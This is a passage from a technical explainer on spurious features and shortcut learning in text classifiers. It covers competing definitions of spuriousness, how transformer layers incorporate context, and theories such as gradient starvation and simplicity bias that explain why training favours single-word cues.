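Veitch and colleagues tested this on Amazon clothing reviews with two labels that sentiment shouldn't affect: whether readers found the review helpful and whether the product had a "Clothing" tag. They made sentiment agree with the label in 30% of the training examples and varied that share in the test data. When the share in the test data reached 80%, the ordinary helpfulness classifier did worse than chance. Penalising violations of the appropriate condition made classifiers more robust, but on the clothing-tag task the wrong penalty made the classifier more sensitive to swapped adjectives. Words like "great" and "terrible" were irrelevant cues here, so whether a word is spurious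 depends on what we want to predict.

For "Spielberg", the requirement gives the right answer if $Z$ is the director's name. For "unpredictable", a suitable $Z$ is hard to find. If $Z$ is the word itself, the classifier must ignore a word it should use. If $Z$ is the topic, the classifier must treat "unpredictable plot" and "unpredictable steering" alike, which is the mistake we want to avoid. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that an invariant classifier discards any part of the text that depends on both $Z$ and the label, even if that part is useful in every domain. A reviewer's choice of "unpredictable" depends on both the topic and the opinion, so the classifier would discard it.

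### Necessary but not sufficient

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, provide a category that suits "unpredictable" better. They measure two things about a word $x_i$ and a label $y$, given the rest of the text $X_{-i}$:

$$\text{PN} = p\left(Y_{X_i \neq x_i} \neq y \mid X_i = x_i,\; X_{-i},\; Y = y\right)$$

$$\text{PS} = p\left(Y_{X_i = x_i} = y \mid X_i \neq x_i,\; X_{-i},\; Y \neq y\right)$$

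The probability of necessity, PN, is the chance that the label would change if another suitable word replaced this one. The probability of sufficiency, PS, is the chance that putting the word into a text with a different label would produce label $y$. Joshi and colleagues average each probability over the contexts where it applies.

"Spielberg" has both a low probability of necessity (PN) and a low probability of sufficiency (PS). "Not" has a high PN, because removing it often changes the label, but a low PS, because its effect depends on the words around it. "Unpredictable" resembles "not", because replacing it in "an unpredictable plot" can easily turn praise into criticism, but adding it to a complaint about steering won't turn the complaint into praise.

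Joshi and colleagues define a word's spuriousness as $1 - \text{PS}$, so both "Spielberg" and "unpredictable" count as spurious. They admit this may be too strict, since context can change the effect of almost any word. The more useful distinction is between irrelevant words, which have a low PN, and words that are necessary but not sufficient.

This distinction isn't completely clear-cut either. Because the scores are averages over contexts, "unpredictable" has a higher PS for praise in film reviews than in car reviews. Its PN also depends on the length of the text. Replacing one adjective will rarely change the overall label of a long review that praises the acting, the music and the ending, so the PN of "unpredictable" may be almost as low as that of "Spielberg". A name can also sometimes be necessary, as in Joshi and colleagues' example of a review that says a film is on a similar level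 to *Titanic*.

### Where the definitions disagree

Some newer definitions depend on what a particular classifier does with a word. *RAZOR* (Yang, Prenkaj and Kasneci, 2024) defines a shortcut in a given text as a set of tokens that makes up no more than half of the text and leads to the same wrong prediction as the whole text. By this definition, "unpredictable" could be a shortcut in a car review but not in a film review that the classifier gets right.

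In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) defined an artifact as any feature in the data that changes the probability of a label. They tested separately whether a classifier relies on an artifact by editing it out of texts, and found no such reliance in sentiment classifiers. But they looked for patterns that aren't logically necessary for the task, and their edits had to preserve the meaning that determines the label. Their result is therefore little evidence about words like "unpredictable", which often can't be removed without changing that meaning.

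| Definition | "Spielberg" | "Unpredictable" |
|---|---|---|
| Gardner and colleagues: it predicts the label by itself | Spurious | Spurious in film or car reviews, but not in the pooled reviews |
| Eisenstein: it predicts the label, but replacing it wouldn't change the label | Spurious | Real |
| Veitch and colleagues: the prediction should be invariant to it | Yes | No |
| Joshi and colleagues: necessity and sufficiency | Irrelevant | Necessary but not sufficient |
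| Yang and colleagues: it leads to a wrong prediction | Depends on the review | Depends on the review |

The disagreement partly reflects different aims. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024; journal version 2026) reviews how researchers use the word "spurious". Very few rely on a formal causal definition. Some object to correlations that are irrelevant to the task, others to correlations that don't generalise, that a person wouldn't use or that could cause harm. "Unpredictable" is relevant, and people use it to judge reviews. But a rule based on the word alone doesn't generalise, so it is a shortcut even though the word is real evidence.

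### Deleting a cue or combining it with its context

A classifier can perform well without an irrelevant cue. In *Analyzing Biases to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification Tasks*, Liusie, Raina and colleagues (2022) trained BERT on only the shuffled stop words of each text, such as "and", "of" and "the". It still classified 69% of IMDb film reviews and 77% of Yelp reviews correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. But classifiers don't need the information in stop words to perform well on reviews from the same source as their training data.

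Deleting a necessary cue does much more harm than deleting an irrelevant one. Joshi and colleagues compared two cues in sentence pairs similar to those in SNLI. One was "!!", an irrelevant cue they had added to the data. The other was how many words the two sentences shared, which is necessary because changing a shared word often changes how the sentences are related. Removing information about "!!" from the model's internal vectors hardly affected its accuracy, but removing information about shared words greatly reduced accuracy on the examples where that cue was misleading. In the same way, a classifier that can't detect "unpredictable" can't learn that the word is praise for a plot and criticism of steering.

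The two kinds of cue also need different tests. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes invariance tests, which change something irrelevant and check that the prediction stays the same, from sensitivity tests, which make a small change that should reverse the prediction. For example, replacing "Spielberg" with another director is an invariance test, while replacing "plot" with "steering" in "the plot is unpredictable" is a sensitivity test.

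A failed sensitivity test is harder to interpret, because the new words may themselves cause errors. Joshi and colleagues tested one model on two sets of sentence pairs. The sentences in each pair shared most of their words, but the first didn't imply the second. The model got 94% right on pairs like those in its training data but only 56% on a set with less familiar grammar. A classifier trained on film reviews might likewise misjudge "the steering is unpredictable" either because it gives "unpredictable" too much weight or because it has learned too little about steering.

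## What can the early layers decide without context?

The simplest text classifier gives every token a fixed score and adds the scores up. A network would work this way if it summed the embeddings $x_t$ of a review's tokens and passed the sum straight to the output layer, because

$$w \cdot \sum_t x_t = \sum_t w \cdot x_t$$

Each token then contributes the same amount whatever stands next to it. Such a classifier can't represent a polarity reversal, however much data we train it on. Let $u = 1$ if a review contains "unpredictable" and $d = 1$ if it contains a word that marks it as a car review, with both zero otherwise. The score is

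$$s(u,d) = b + a\,u + c\,d$$

Adding "unpredictable" to a film review changes the score by $s(1,0) - s(0,0) = a$. Adding it to a car review changes the score by $s(1,1) - s(0,1) = (b+a+c) - (b+c) = a$. For the sentiment to reverse, the first change would have to be positive and the second negative, but both equal $a$. More car words, such as "engine" and "brakes", add terms that cancel in the same way.

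In the invented reviews from earlier, the word should add 1.39 to the score of a film review and subtract 2.20 from that of a car review. For that we need an interaction term, which counts only when both $u$ and $d$ are 1:

$$s(u,d) = b + a\,u + c\,d + e\,u\,d$$

The word now adds $a$ in a film review and $a + e$ in a car review, so $a = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$ and $e = -\ln 9 - \ln 4 = -\ln 36 \approx -3.58$. The film weight therefore overstated the odds for a car review by a factor of 36. The interaction $e$ is larger in magnitude than the word's weight in either domain because it has to cancel the positive film weight as well as supply the negative car weight.

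Without that term, training on both domains leaves the word almost neutral, as in the pooled reviews.

### Exclusive or

An additive classifier can still get some of the verdicts right by relying on other words. If "plot" adds 1 and "steering" subtracts 1, it will approve of an unpredictable plot and disapprove of unpredictable steering without giving "unpredictable" any weight at all. But it will also approve of a predictable plot and disapprove of predictable steering. Let $u$ now distinguish "unpredictable" from "predictable", and $d$ "steering" from "plot":

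| Phrase | $u$ | $d$ | Verdict | $-1 + 2u + 2d - 4ud$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| predictable plot | 0 | 0 | negative | −1 |
| unpredictable plot | 1 | 0 | positive | +1 |
| predictable steering | 0 | 1 | positive | +1 |
| unpredictable steering | 1 | 1 | negative | −1 |

The verdict is positive when exactly one of $u$ and $d$ is 1, which makes it an exclusive or (XOR). To classify all four phrases correctly, an additive score would need $s(1,0) + s(0,1) > 0$ for the two positive phrases and $s(0,0) + s(1,1) < 0$ for the two negative ones. Both sums equal $2b + a + c$, so the score gets at least one phrase wrong. The last column shows that adding one interaction term is enough to get all four right. Schwartz and Stanovsky's four texts, from "very good" to "not bad", have the same structure, with negation in place of the domain.

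### What the proof leaves open

The proof is about adding scores, and early layers can do more than add. Suppose a network first sums the embeddings and then applies a nonlinear function. From the sum it can read off $u + d$, and

$$s = -1 + 2(u+d) - 4\max(0,\; u+d-1)$$

gives the same four scores as the table. The order of the two steps matters. If the network applied the nonlinear function to each word separately and summed afterwards, every word would again have a fixed score.

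Summing or averaging word embeddings discards which word goes with which. For example, a review of a driving game might say "unpredictable plot, predictable steering", which is all praise, while another says "predictable plot, unpredictable steering", which is all complaint. The two reviews contain the same words, so they have the same average embedding, and no function of that average can tell them apart.

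A two-layer transformer can interpret a word using its context. The first layer can combine "unpredictable" with its neighbour "plot", and an attention head in the second can carry the result to the classification marker. Training may or may not find this solution when a single word already predicts most of the labels. Theorists have studied this question with XOR as the signal to be learned.

### The direct path and the first attention head

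Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, worked out what the shortest routes through a transformer can contribute. They began with a language model that has no layers and passes each embedding straight to the output. Its only input is the current token, so it can at best learn which tokens tend to come next, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Deeper models keep this direct path as one term in a sum over all routes from input to output.

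In a classifier that averages the final vectors of all positions, the direct path would give "unpredictable" a fixed score, just as in the additive case. BERT's classifier uses only the marker's final vector, so its direct path carries the marker's embedding, which is the same for every review. The shortest route from "unpredictable" to the classifier is through one attention head in the first layer.

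That head, taken alone, hardly improves on addition. The marker's query is the same in every review, so token $i$ gets a strength $\alpha_i = \exp(q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{m})$ that depends only on the token and its position. Let $v_i$ be what the token's value would contribute to the score. Leaving out the rescaling step, the head's output exceeds a threshold $\theta$ when

$$\frac{\sum_i \alpha_i v_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i} > \theta \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \sum_i \alpha_i\,(v_i - \theta) > 0$$

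The right-hand side is a sum of fixed numbers, one per token, so a single head can't solve XOR either. Several heads together can, because each head divides by a different total.

Elhage and colleagues also note that if we record the attention weights of an attention-only model in one run and hold them fixed in a second, the output becomes a linear function of the tokens. Context therefore affects the output only by changing the weights. Since these weights are never negative, a first-layer head can make the contribution of "unpredictable" larger or smaller, but it can't change that contribution from positive to negative. Reversing it requires a second head that writes the opposite signal, or an MLP layer.

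Elhage and colleagues found errors of this kind in real one-layer models. One head made "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at", so it also had to make "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely. The current word determines how much the head copies from "keep", but not what it copies. The researchers say their examples are slightly cherry-picked, but that such errors are very common.

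### How context enters with depth

These arguments establish what a layer could compute. To see what trained models do, Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, compared the vectors of the same word $w$ in $n$ different sentences:

$$\text{SelfSim}_\ell(w) = \frac{1}{n^2-n}\sum_{j}\sum_{k \neq j} \cos\left(h_\ell^{(j)}, h_\ell^{(k)}\right)$$

The cosine is 1 for two vectors that point the same way. Even unrelated words have similar vectors in these models, so Ethayarajh subtracted the average similarity of random words. In BERT, GPT-2 (an early language model from OpenAI) and ELMo (an older design), the adjusted similarity fell on average from layer to layer, which means a word's vector depended more and more on its sentence. But "the" and "of" varied more than almost any other words, and they hardly have competing meanings. A large change in a word's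 vector therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model has resolved the word's meaning.

Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, tested where in BERT particular facts about a sentence become readable by giving a probe access to more and more layers and noting where its answers improved. Parts of speech became readable first, then grammatical structure, then who did what to whom. For many tasks, most of the improvement came within the first seven of 24 layers. They attributed this to examples that a probe can guess from "shallow statistics". Harder examples needed more layers. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", probes on the lower layers labelled "toronto" as a city, its usual meaning, and only later ones labelled it as a sports team.

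Later work on larger language models found a less steady trend. In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) compared the vectors for words such as "bank" in two contexts in GPT-2, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B. The two vectors for a word moved apart up to the middle layers and then partly came back together. In Qwen, the median cosine distance was 0.38 in the early layers, 0.63 in the middle and 0.42 in the late ones.

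They also used activation patching, which means running a model on one sentence while replacing one of its internal vectors with the corresponding vector from another sentence. When they swapped Qwen's vectors in the late layers, about 95% of its ten most likely next tokens matched those for the other sentence, compared with only about 24% in the early layers. The predictions for each pair could already overlap by anything under 40% before the swap, so an early swap may have changed almost nothing. The original context was still available to the later layers from the other positions.

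Models also differ in the layer at which context settles a word's meaning. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) cites a study that found word meaning easiest to read around layers 6–8 of Llama-2's 32, whereas in models like BERT the later layers are usually more informative. *Trick or Neat* (2025) could not decode whether a sentence was ambiguous using the first, context-free layer. By layer 6, a probe on the last noun was right 83% of the time in Llama-3 and 93% in Gemma.

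A model that separates the senses of "bank" early could still treat an unpredictable plot and unpredictable steering alike, because "unpredictable" has the same sense in both.

### Word polarity comes early

Hatua (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, studied sentiment by patching GPT-2's twelve layers with vectors from sentences of the opposite sentiment. Swapping a sentiment word had the strongest effect in the first four layers, where the effect hardly depended on the rest of the sentence (its variability was 0.038, against 0.356 in the later layers). Negation and sarcasm had their largest effects in the last layer.

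The exception is the case closest to a polarity reversal. Hatua changed "the horror movie was haunting" to "the romantic comedy was haunting", which turns praise into a complaint. The abstract lists domain shifts among the effects that GPT-2 handles late, but in the results the effect of this change was largest at layer 2, followed by layers 3 and 4. GPT-2 may combine genre and adjective early, perhaps because they are so close together in the sentence. Or patching may have located the layers where information about the genre leaves the word "horror", and GPT-2 combines it with the adjective elsewhere. The evidence comes from constructed sentences and one small model from 2019, so I would not rely much on either explanation.

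Probes on Llama models show a similar pattern when they pool the vectors of all tokens. In *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the sentiment of film reviews from each layer. When they used only the last token's vector in Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on short review sentences peaked at 95.3% in layer 14. When they pooled the vectors of all tokens, accuracy was 96.05% in layer 3 and 95.99% in layer 14, a difference of one sentence in a test set of 1,821. The sentiment was therefore already readable by layer 3, and it had reached the last token by the middle layers.

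The same choice may explain why *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025), which probed the last token, found that information about emotions peaked at layer 10 of 16 in Llama 3.2 1B. Di Palma and colleagues used only film reviews to test for positive and negative sentiment, so a probe could score well at layer 3 by learning what each word usually means in film reviews. Their result doesn't show whether layer 3 distinguishes a word describing a plot from the same word describing steering.

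### Where a sentence's sentiment collects

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* that a single direction in a model's vector space captures much of the difference between positive and negative sentiment. They filled the template "I thought this movie was …, I … it" with positive or negative words and compared the resulting vectors. The simplest of their five methods subtracts the average vector of the negative adjectives from that of the positive ones, and the other four gave similar directions.

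In GPT-2's first layer, this direction picks out positive and negative words in ordinary web text. It reflects their usual polarity, which the context can reverse. In phrases like "you never fail" and "don't doubt it", "fail" and "doubt" start out negative and become positive a few layers later. Across 27 examples of negation, 78% to 100% of the negated words changed sign between layers 1 and 10, depending on the method. Directions from the middle layers carried over best from the template to real film reviews, which suggests those layers encode something more general than a list of good and bad words. Tigges and colleagues did not test whether the direction also changes sign when only the domain changes.

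They then asked how the sentiment reaches the end of the text. Some attention heads copy it straight from the adjective, but much of it first collects at tokens with no sentiment of their own, such as commas, full stops and the word "movie". To measure this, they erased the sentiment direction from the vectors of Pythia-2.8b, an open language model, on film reviews it had classified correctly. Erasing it at every token cut accuracy from 100% to 62%. Erasing it only at the commas cut accuracy to 82%, nearly half as large a drop.

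Full stops mattered more when the final question was further from the relevant phrases. When the question came directly after the phrases, patching the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of patching the phrases themselves. With 22 irrelevant tokens in between, it had 1.15 times the effect.

A word's early polarity can thus influence the prediction through a summary that later layers use, even if those layers never attend to the word again. The route can also be more direct. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) traced an actor-name shortcut from the first MLP layer to attention heads near the output.

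### Reading a verdict before the last layer

Another way to find out what the early layers could decide is to ask for their answer. The logit lens applies the model's final output step to the vector from an earlier layer, as if the remaining layers did not exist. Early vectors may encode information in a different form from the one the output step expects, so the tuned lens first applies a correction that it learns for each layer:

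$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\text{Norm}(h_\ell), \qquad \text{TunedLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Here $W_U$ is the output matrix, and $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ are trained to bring each layer's prediction as close as possible to the final layer's.

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, applied the tuned lens to four language models. In the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top guess for the next token was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time. About 80% of those guesses had changed by the final layer. When they asked the model to classify film reviews, "positive" and "negative" became its top predictions within the first half of the layers, but on average "positive" stayed ahead until the last layer. Because this early preference appears regardless of the review's content, an early prediction of "positive"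 for a review containing "unpredictable" is weak evidence that the word caused it.

An early layer can give the right answer when the last layer gives a wrong one. Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018), in *Shallow-Deep Networks*, attached six small classifiers to the inner layers of image-recognition networks, so that each network could answer before its last layer. One network misclassified 41% of the images in a test with 200 categories. For 16% of all the test images, the network's final answer was wrong but at least one inner classifier was right. For 46 images, only the first inner classifier was right. One of these images showed a banana whose peeled top apparently led the final layer to call it ice cream, while the first classifier responded to its overall shape.

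Something similar could happen with text. In a favourable review of "an unpredictable film about a driver with failing steering", "unpredictable" is positive, as it usually is in film reviews, and a later layer that wrongly connected it with "steering" would make the answer wrong. But Kaya and colleagues studied only images, and their count gives a network seven chances to be right. The count would mean even less with two labels, because any early answer that differs from a wrong final answer would be correct.

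Deciding when to stop is also hard, because the early classifiers' confidence averaged only about 0.3 for correct answers that the network later changed, compared with about 0.6 for other correct answers. Stopping at the first confident answer still raised accuracy by up to 8%.

Stopping early helped much more against a shortcut that Kaya and colleagues planted. They trained a network to label any image with a small white square in the corner as a dog. The fourth inner classifier still recognised 87% of the marked images, but the final layer recognised only 12%. When the network stopped at the first answer with a confidence of at least 0.8, it got 84% right.

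## Why does training settle on the single word?

A two-layer transformer can combine "unpredictable" with the word next to it, so its design doesn't force it to rely on the single word. Whether it learns to use both words depends partly on the training data. A training set made up only of film reviews contains no evidence about how "unpredictable" is used for cars. Adding a few car reviews provides some evidence, but the classifier may still learn little from it.

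### Film reviews alone

The formula $s = b + a\,u + c\,d + e\,u\,d$ gives "unpredictable" one weight in film reviews and another in car reviews. In film reviews $d$ is always zero, so $c$ and $e$ have no effect on the score. A classifier with $e = 0$, which treats the word as praise everywhere, therefore has the same loss on film reviews as one with $e = -3.58$, which would also suit car reviews. Statisticians call such a parameter non-identifiable. More film reviews or a better training method wouldn't determine $e$, because its gradient is zero on every film review.

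How the classifier treats a car review must then depend on something other than the labels. In this small model, $e$ keeps its starting value, or shrinks towards zero if training includes weight decay (a common penalty on large weights). Either way, the film weight tends to carry over to cars. A pretrained model may do better, since its pretraining text included cars and it may already represent unpredictable steering as bad. But the film labels don't train it to use that representation in its verdict.

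Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, discuss a thought experiment that looks similar. A network learns from a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in each position. It can reach zero training loss either by learning to play chess or by following the arrows. They point out that the book contains the information needed to play chess. Film reviews also contain some evidence that the word's neighbours matter, but they lack the information needed to judge the word when it describes steering.

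### What each example contributes

Suppose the training set has 100 short reviews, of which 95 describe a plot as predictable or unpredictable and 5 describe steering that way. The labels follow the exclusive-or table, where each word has the opposite sentiment when it describes steering. A rule based on the word alone gets 95 reviews right, but one that also uses the noun gets all 100, so this time the contextual rule fits the data better.

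To see why training may still favour the word, write the label as $y = +1$ for a positive review and $y = -1$ for a negative one. The cross-entropy loss is then $\ln(1+e^{-ys})$. The product $ys$ is called the margin. It is positive when the classifier is right, and it grows with the classifier's confidence. For any weight $\theta$ in the network, gradient descent changes $\theta$ in proportion to

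$$-\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\ln(1+e^{-ys}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{ys}}\cdot y\cdot\frac{\partial s}{\partial\theta}$$

The last factor is how strongly $\theta$ affects the score, and $y$ gives the direction in which the score should move. The first factor is the probability the classifier currently assigns to the wrong label. It falls from 0.5 for an undecided classifier to less than 0.01 at a margin of 5. An example that the classifier already labels correctly with high confidence therefore has almost no influence on any weight, including weights that didn't contribute to the correct label.

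Let $w$ be $+1$ for "unpredictable" and $-1$ for "predictable", and let $v$ be a contextual feature that is $+1$ whenever the whole phrase is praise and $-1$ otherwise. The score is $s = a\,w + k\,v$. The word is available from the start, but the network has to build $v$ by combining two words, so we hold $k$ at zero and let only $a$ grow. The table adds up the gradients over all 100 reviews:

| Weight on the word, $a$ | Error factor, each film review | Error factor, each car review | Total pull on the word | Total pull on the context |
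|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 45.0 | 50.0 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 21.9 | 29.2 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 6.9 | 15.7 |
| 2.94 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 9.5 |

The film reviews increase the word's weight and the car reviews decrease it, until the two effects balance at $a = \ln 19 \approx 2.94$. By then the average loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.20, and the gradient towards using context has shrunk by about four-fifths, although the network has learned nothing about context.

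The remaining gradient isn't zero, and half of it comes from the five car reviews. If $v$ were a ready-made input, the first step would favour it over the word, by 50 to 45. So the shrinking gradient explains why learning the context slows down once the word is in use, but it doesn't explain why the word gets ahead in the first place or why the remaining gradient doesn't eventually correct the mistake.

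### Gradient starvation

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this slowdown gradient starvation. It studied a network whose inputs all contained one feature while only some contained a second. The common feature left little gradient for learning the rarer one.

Pezeshki and colleagues extended the idea to features that differ in strength. They studied very wide networks, which behave during training almost like linear functions of their weights. In that setting they could split what the network learns into separate directions, each with a strength $r_j$, and compute the network's final response $z_j$ to each one. For two features that occur together in the examples, with $r_1 > r_2$, they proved that

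$$\frac{dz_2}{d(r_1^2)} < 0$$

Strengthening the stronger feature reduces how much the network ends up learning about the weaker one. The proof assumes two classes, two features and only a slight coupling between them.

The simplest experiment used points in a plane and a network with 500 hidden units. When no straight line could separate the two classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After a slight shift of the points, a straight line could just separate the classes, and the network then used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay and a different optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates) didn't restore the curved boundary.

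They also trained networks on handwritten digits coloured red or green. The colour matched the label in 80% or 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images, and networks trained in the ordinary way classified only 23.7% of the test images correctly. This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong. The digit's shape could therefore predict at most 75% of the labels, and a classifier that fitted the training data as well as possible would have relied on colour.

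A task with celebrity photographs is a better test because hair colour does determine the label. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training images. An ordinary network classified hair colour correctly in 94.6% of all test images but in only 40.4% of the worst-scoring group. When Pezeshki and colleagues added a penalty on the squared score, which discourages extreme confidence, accuracy in that group rose to 83.2%.

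### Simple features first

Networks may learn the word early partly because those trained by gradient descent tend to learn simple rules before complex ones. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to classify as well as possible with that feature. A word that always indicates the same verdict needs one piece, while the exclusive-or needs at least two.

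In the synthetic data, a single threshold on one coordinate separated the classes, while the other coordinates arranged the classes in alternating bands. Each coordinate predicted the label perfectly by itself, but the networks relied only on the simple one, even when there were 249 banded ones. Shuffling the values of the banded coordinates between examples left the scores essentially unchanged, while shuffling those of the simple coordinate reduced them to chance.

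The same thing happened with images of a handwritten 0 or 1 stacked on a photograph of a car or truck. The networks did not use the photograph, even though a network trained on the photographs alone got 95.4% right.

The experiment closest to the 95/5 mixture made the simple coordinate less reliable. It carried no information for 10% of the examples, so it could predict only 95% of the labels, while each banded coordinate still predicted all of them. Networks still relied only on the simple coordinate and got about 95% of new examples right. They classified at least 98% of their training examples correctly, so they must have fitted many of the uninformative ones in a way that didn't generalise, presumably by memorising them. When the researchers removed the simple coordinate, the same networks learned the bands and reached 100%.

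Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this for a network with one hidden layer, but they used the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1-ys)$. Its gradient is exactly zero once the margin reaches 1, so a fully predictive simple feature can stop all further learning. Under cross-entropy, the gradient only becomes small. In the noisy experiment, the simple coordinate gave no information about the labels of the hard examples, whereas "unpredictable" points to the wrong sentiment in the five car reviews, so those reviews keep a large gradient.

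### The cheapest way to be confident

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, asked why a classifier would keep a shortcut when another feature is equally simple and always right. They gave a linear classifier 300 input features. One was the correct label, as $+1$ or $-1$. Another was a shortcut, $+10$ or $-10$, whose sign matched the label 90% of the time. The other 298 were random noise.

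The classifier got all 1,000 training examples right, with a loss of around $10^{-9}$. On test data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time, it scored below 40%, and even after 50,000 passes through the training data it did no better than chance. It had used the shortcut for most of the training examples and fitted the exceptions using the noise in them.

The proposed explanation starts from a known property of cross-entropy. If some linear rule classifies every training example correctly, larger weights can always reduce the loss further, so gradient descent never reaches a final set of weights. But the direction of the weights converges to that of the max-margin solution, the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1.

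An invented example shows why that solution can favour the shortcut. Take 1,000 training examples with 10 exceptions, and 1,000 noise inputs. Relying on the correct feature takes a weight of 1, and the squared length of the weight vector is also 1. Relying on the shortcut takes a weight of only 0.1, because the shortcut is ten times as large. This gives a margin of 1 on 990 examples and −1 on the 10 exceptions, each of which needs another 2. Adding 0.002 times an exception's own noise (with the sign of its label) supplies that, since its 1,000 noise values have a squared length of about 1,000. Each repair adds $0.002^2 \times 1{,}000 = 0.004$ to the squared length of the weights:

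$$0.1^2 + 10 \times 0.004 = 0.05$$

The repairs slightly disturb the other margins, and correcting for this raises the total to roughly 0.1, still far below 1. So under this criterion, memorising the exceptions gives a smaller total than using the feature that is always right.

In text, the noise would be incidental details. A classifier could get its five car reviews right by remembering that one mentions a Ford and another a dealer in Leeds, and still treat "unpredictable" as praise in the next car review. The remaining pull in the table can therefore disappear without the network learning to use context.

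Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur had given a related explanation that does not rely on memorised noise in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020). They found that the weights needed to classify images by their core features grow with the number of images. A network can therefore keep its weights smaller by using the shortcut for most images and core features mainly for the exceptions.

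Puli and colleagues proved their result for linear classifiers with a sufficiently large shortcut and few enough exceptions. Whether a word's polarity is "larger" in this sense than its meaning in context depends on how the network represents both. They also tested their explanation on real data by changing the loss so that it no longer rewards ever larger margins. In a dataset of online comments, where mentions of particular demographic groups are a misleading sign of toxicity, accuracy in the worst group rose from 60% to between 68% and 70%, averaged over only two runs.

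One of Puli and colleagues' four modified losses uses the squared-score penalty that Pezeshki and colleagues also used. Pezeshki and colleagues say the penalty works by stopping features from interfering with each other, while Puli and colleagues say it works by evening out the margins. The penalty's success alone doesn't show which explanation is right. But it also helped in Puli and colleagues' linear task, where an assumption of Pezeshki and colleagues' starvation theory doesn't hold.

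The size of the problem also depends on ordinary training settings. On the celebrity photographs, Puli and colleagues changed the worst-group accuracy of standard training by more than 20 percentage points by adjusting only the learning rate and weight decay. Their best setting reached 73%, compared with the 40% that Pezeshki and colleagues reported.

### Predictivity and availability

Hermann and colleagues separate two properties that the other accounts tend to mix. A feature's predictivity is how often it indicates the right label, and its availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input. To vary these properties independently, they generated a core feature that was right 90% of the time and a shortcut that was right less often. They multiplied each feature by a chosen factor and embedded both in a vector of 100 numbers. Even the statistically optimal classifier would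 give the shortcut some weight, so they counted only reliance beyond that amount.

When the shortcut was 64 times as large as the core feature, networks relied on it too much even though it was right only 85% of the time. Deeper networks were more biased toward the shortcut. Linear networks were almost unbiased, but a single hidden layer with a nonlinear function was enough to create the bias. An image network showed the same bias when given pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the label. It relied more on the larger shape even when that shape's colour was the less reliable indicator.

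Their theory, for wide two-layer networks, predicts that a network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product $\alpha\mu$, where $\alpha$ is the feature's availability and $\mu$ is the distance from each class's average to the midpoint. A cue that is right 85% of the time has $\mu \approx 1.04$, and one that is right 90% of the time has $\mu \approx 1.28$. The network would therefore be more sensitive to the less reliable cue once that cue was more than about 1.24 times as available. The derivation rests on several approximations, so this threshold is only a rough estimate.

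Differences in the data probably explain why Hermann and colleagues found linear models almost unbiased while Puli and colleagues' linear classifier did badly. In Hermann and colleagues' data, the core feature was sometimes wrong and there were no noise inputs to memorise, so no linear rule could fit every example. The loss then has a minimum at finite weights, and a linear classifier can reach it by giving a large feature a small weight. Puli and colleagues' task has no such minimum, and the size of each feature affects the direction in which the weights grow.

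The context around "unpredictable" is more predictive of sentiment than the word itself, but the word is more available because the network can use it without combining two positions. However, Hermann and colleagues didn't study text, and nobody can determine a word's availability from the embedding table.

### A theorem about exclusive-or

These accounts describe either where training ends or which feature a trained network relies on. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) instead tracks how the weights change during training with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates them using a small batch of examples at a time.

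Each input is a list of $D$ numbers, all $+1$ or $-1$. The first two determine the label by exclusive-or, and the third is a shortcut that agrees with the label except in a share $\lambda$ of cases:

$$y = -x_1x_2, \qquad \Pr(x_3 = y) = 1-\lambda$$

The rest are random. The network has $p$ hidden units, and training adjusts both the input weights $w_j$ and the output weights $a_j$:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{j=1}^{p} a_j \max(0,\; w_j\cdot x)$$

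Four hidden units are enough to compute $\frac{1}{2}\left(|x_1-x_2| - |x_1+x_2|\right)$, which equals $y$ for every input. Earlier work had shown that SGD can learn the exclusive-or from only slightly more than $D$ examples if there is no shortcut.

With the shortcut, training goes through three phases. In the first, which is very short, each unit's weight on $x_3$ takes the same sign as the unit's output weight. The two weights then reinforce each other, and in the second phase the weight on $x_3$ grows exponentially.

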